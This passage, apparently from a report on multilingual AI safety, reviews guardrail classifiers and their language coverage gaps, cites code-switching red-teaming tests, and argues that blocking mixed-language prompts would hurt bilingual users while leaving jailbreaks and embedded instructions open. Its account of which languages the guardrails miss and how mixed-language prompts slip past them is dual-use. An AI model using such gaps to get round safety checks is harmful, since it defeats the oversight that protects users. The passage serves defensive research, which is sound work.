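Newer guardrail models reduce that computation but still leave gaps. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced BabelGuard, which generates several tokens at once. A small version gives only a verdict, and a larger one also gives reasons. The larger version had the highest average score of the guardrail models tested across six existing benchmarks. One of those benchmarks mixes languages, but the average doesn't show how well the model did on it. BabelGuard's training data covers Arabic, Turkish and several European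 and East Asian languages, but not Hindi, Bengali or Swahili.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) checks the model's answer instead of the prompt. Its multilingual version has only 0.8 billion parameters and averages an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages, compared with 87.1 in English. Checking answers could help with mixed-language prompts, because models in the *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* tests often answered them entirely in English. In those cases, the guardrail model would only have to read ordinary English. The F1 average doesn't show whether this works, because it comes from scores for separate languages.

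### Why blocking mixed-language input is a poor remedy

A developer could reject or flag any input that changes language, but this would affect many ordinary users. Winata and colleagues describe code-switching as highly prevalent in many multilingual communities, and Poplack's recordings of speech in one neighbourhood, East Harlem, contain about 28 switches an hour. No one appears to have published the share of chatbot prompts that mix languages, but the 335 real Korean and English conversations in *OLA* show that people do write to chatbots this way.

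Many prompts also switch languages because the task requires it, such as an English request to translate a Japanese letter or a Spanish request to summarise an English email. A filter would have to allow these prompts, even though they can contain embedded instructions.

Deciding what counts as a switch would also be hard. Linguists disagree over whether single foreign words are switches or borrowings, and a Korean sentence with an English noun may be normal Korean. A filter that looked for changes of script would miss mixtures of Spanish and English but flag English brand names in Arabic text.

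Blocking prompts that switch languages would still let many attacks through, because embedded instructions and jailbreaks can work without a change of language. An attacker can easily rewrite a blocked prompt in one language, but bilingual users would have to change how they normally write.

Users who mix languages already get worse service. Gupta and colleagues report that models make more grammatical and factual errors and behave less safely when they handle mixed-language text. Dan and colleagues add that existing methods for removing toxic language can suppress legitimate dialect and code-switched speech.
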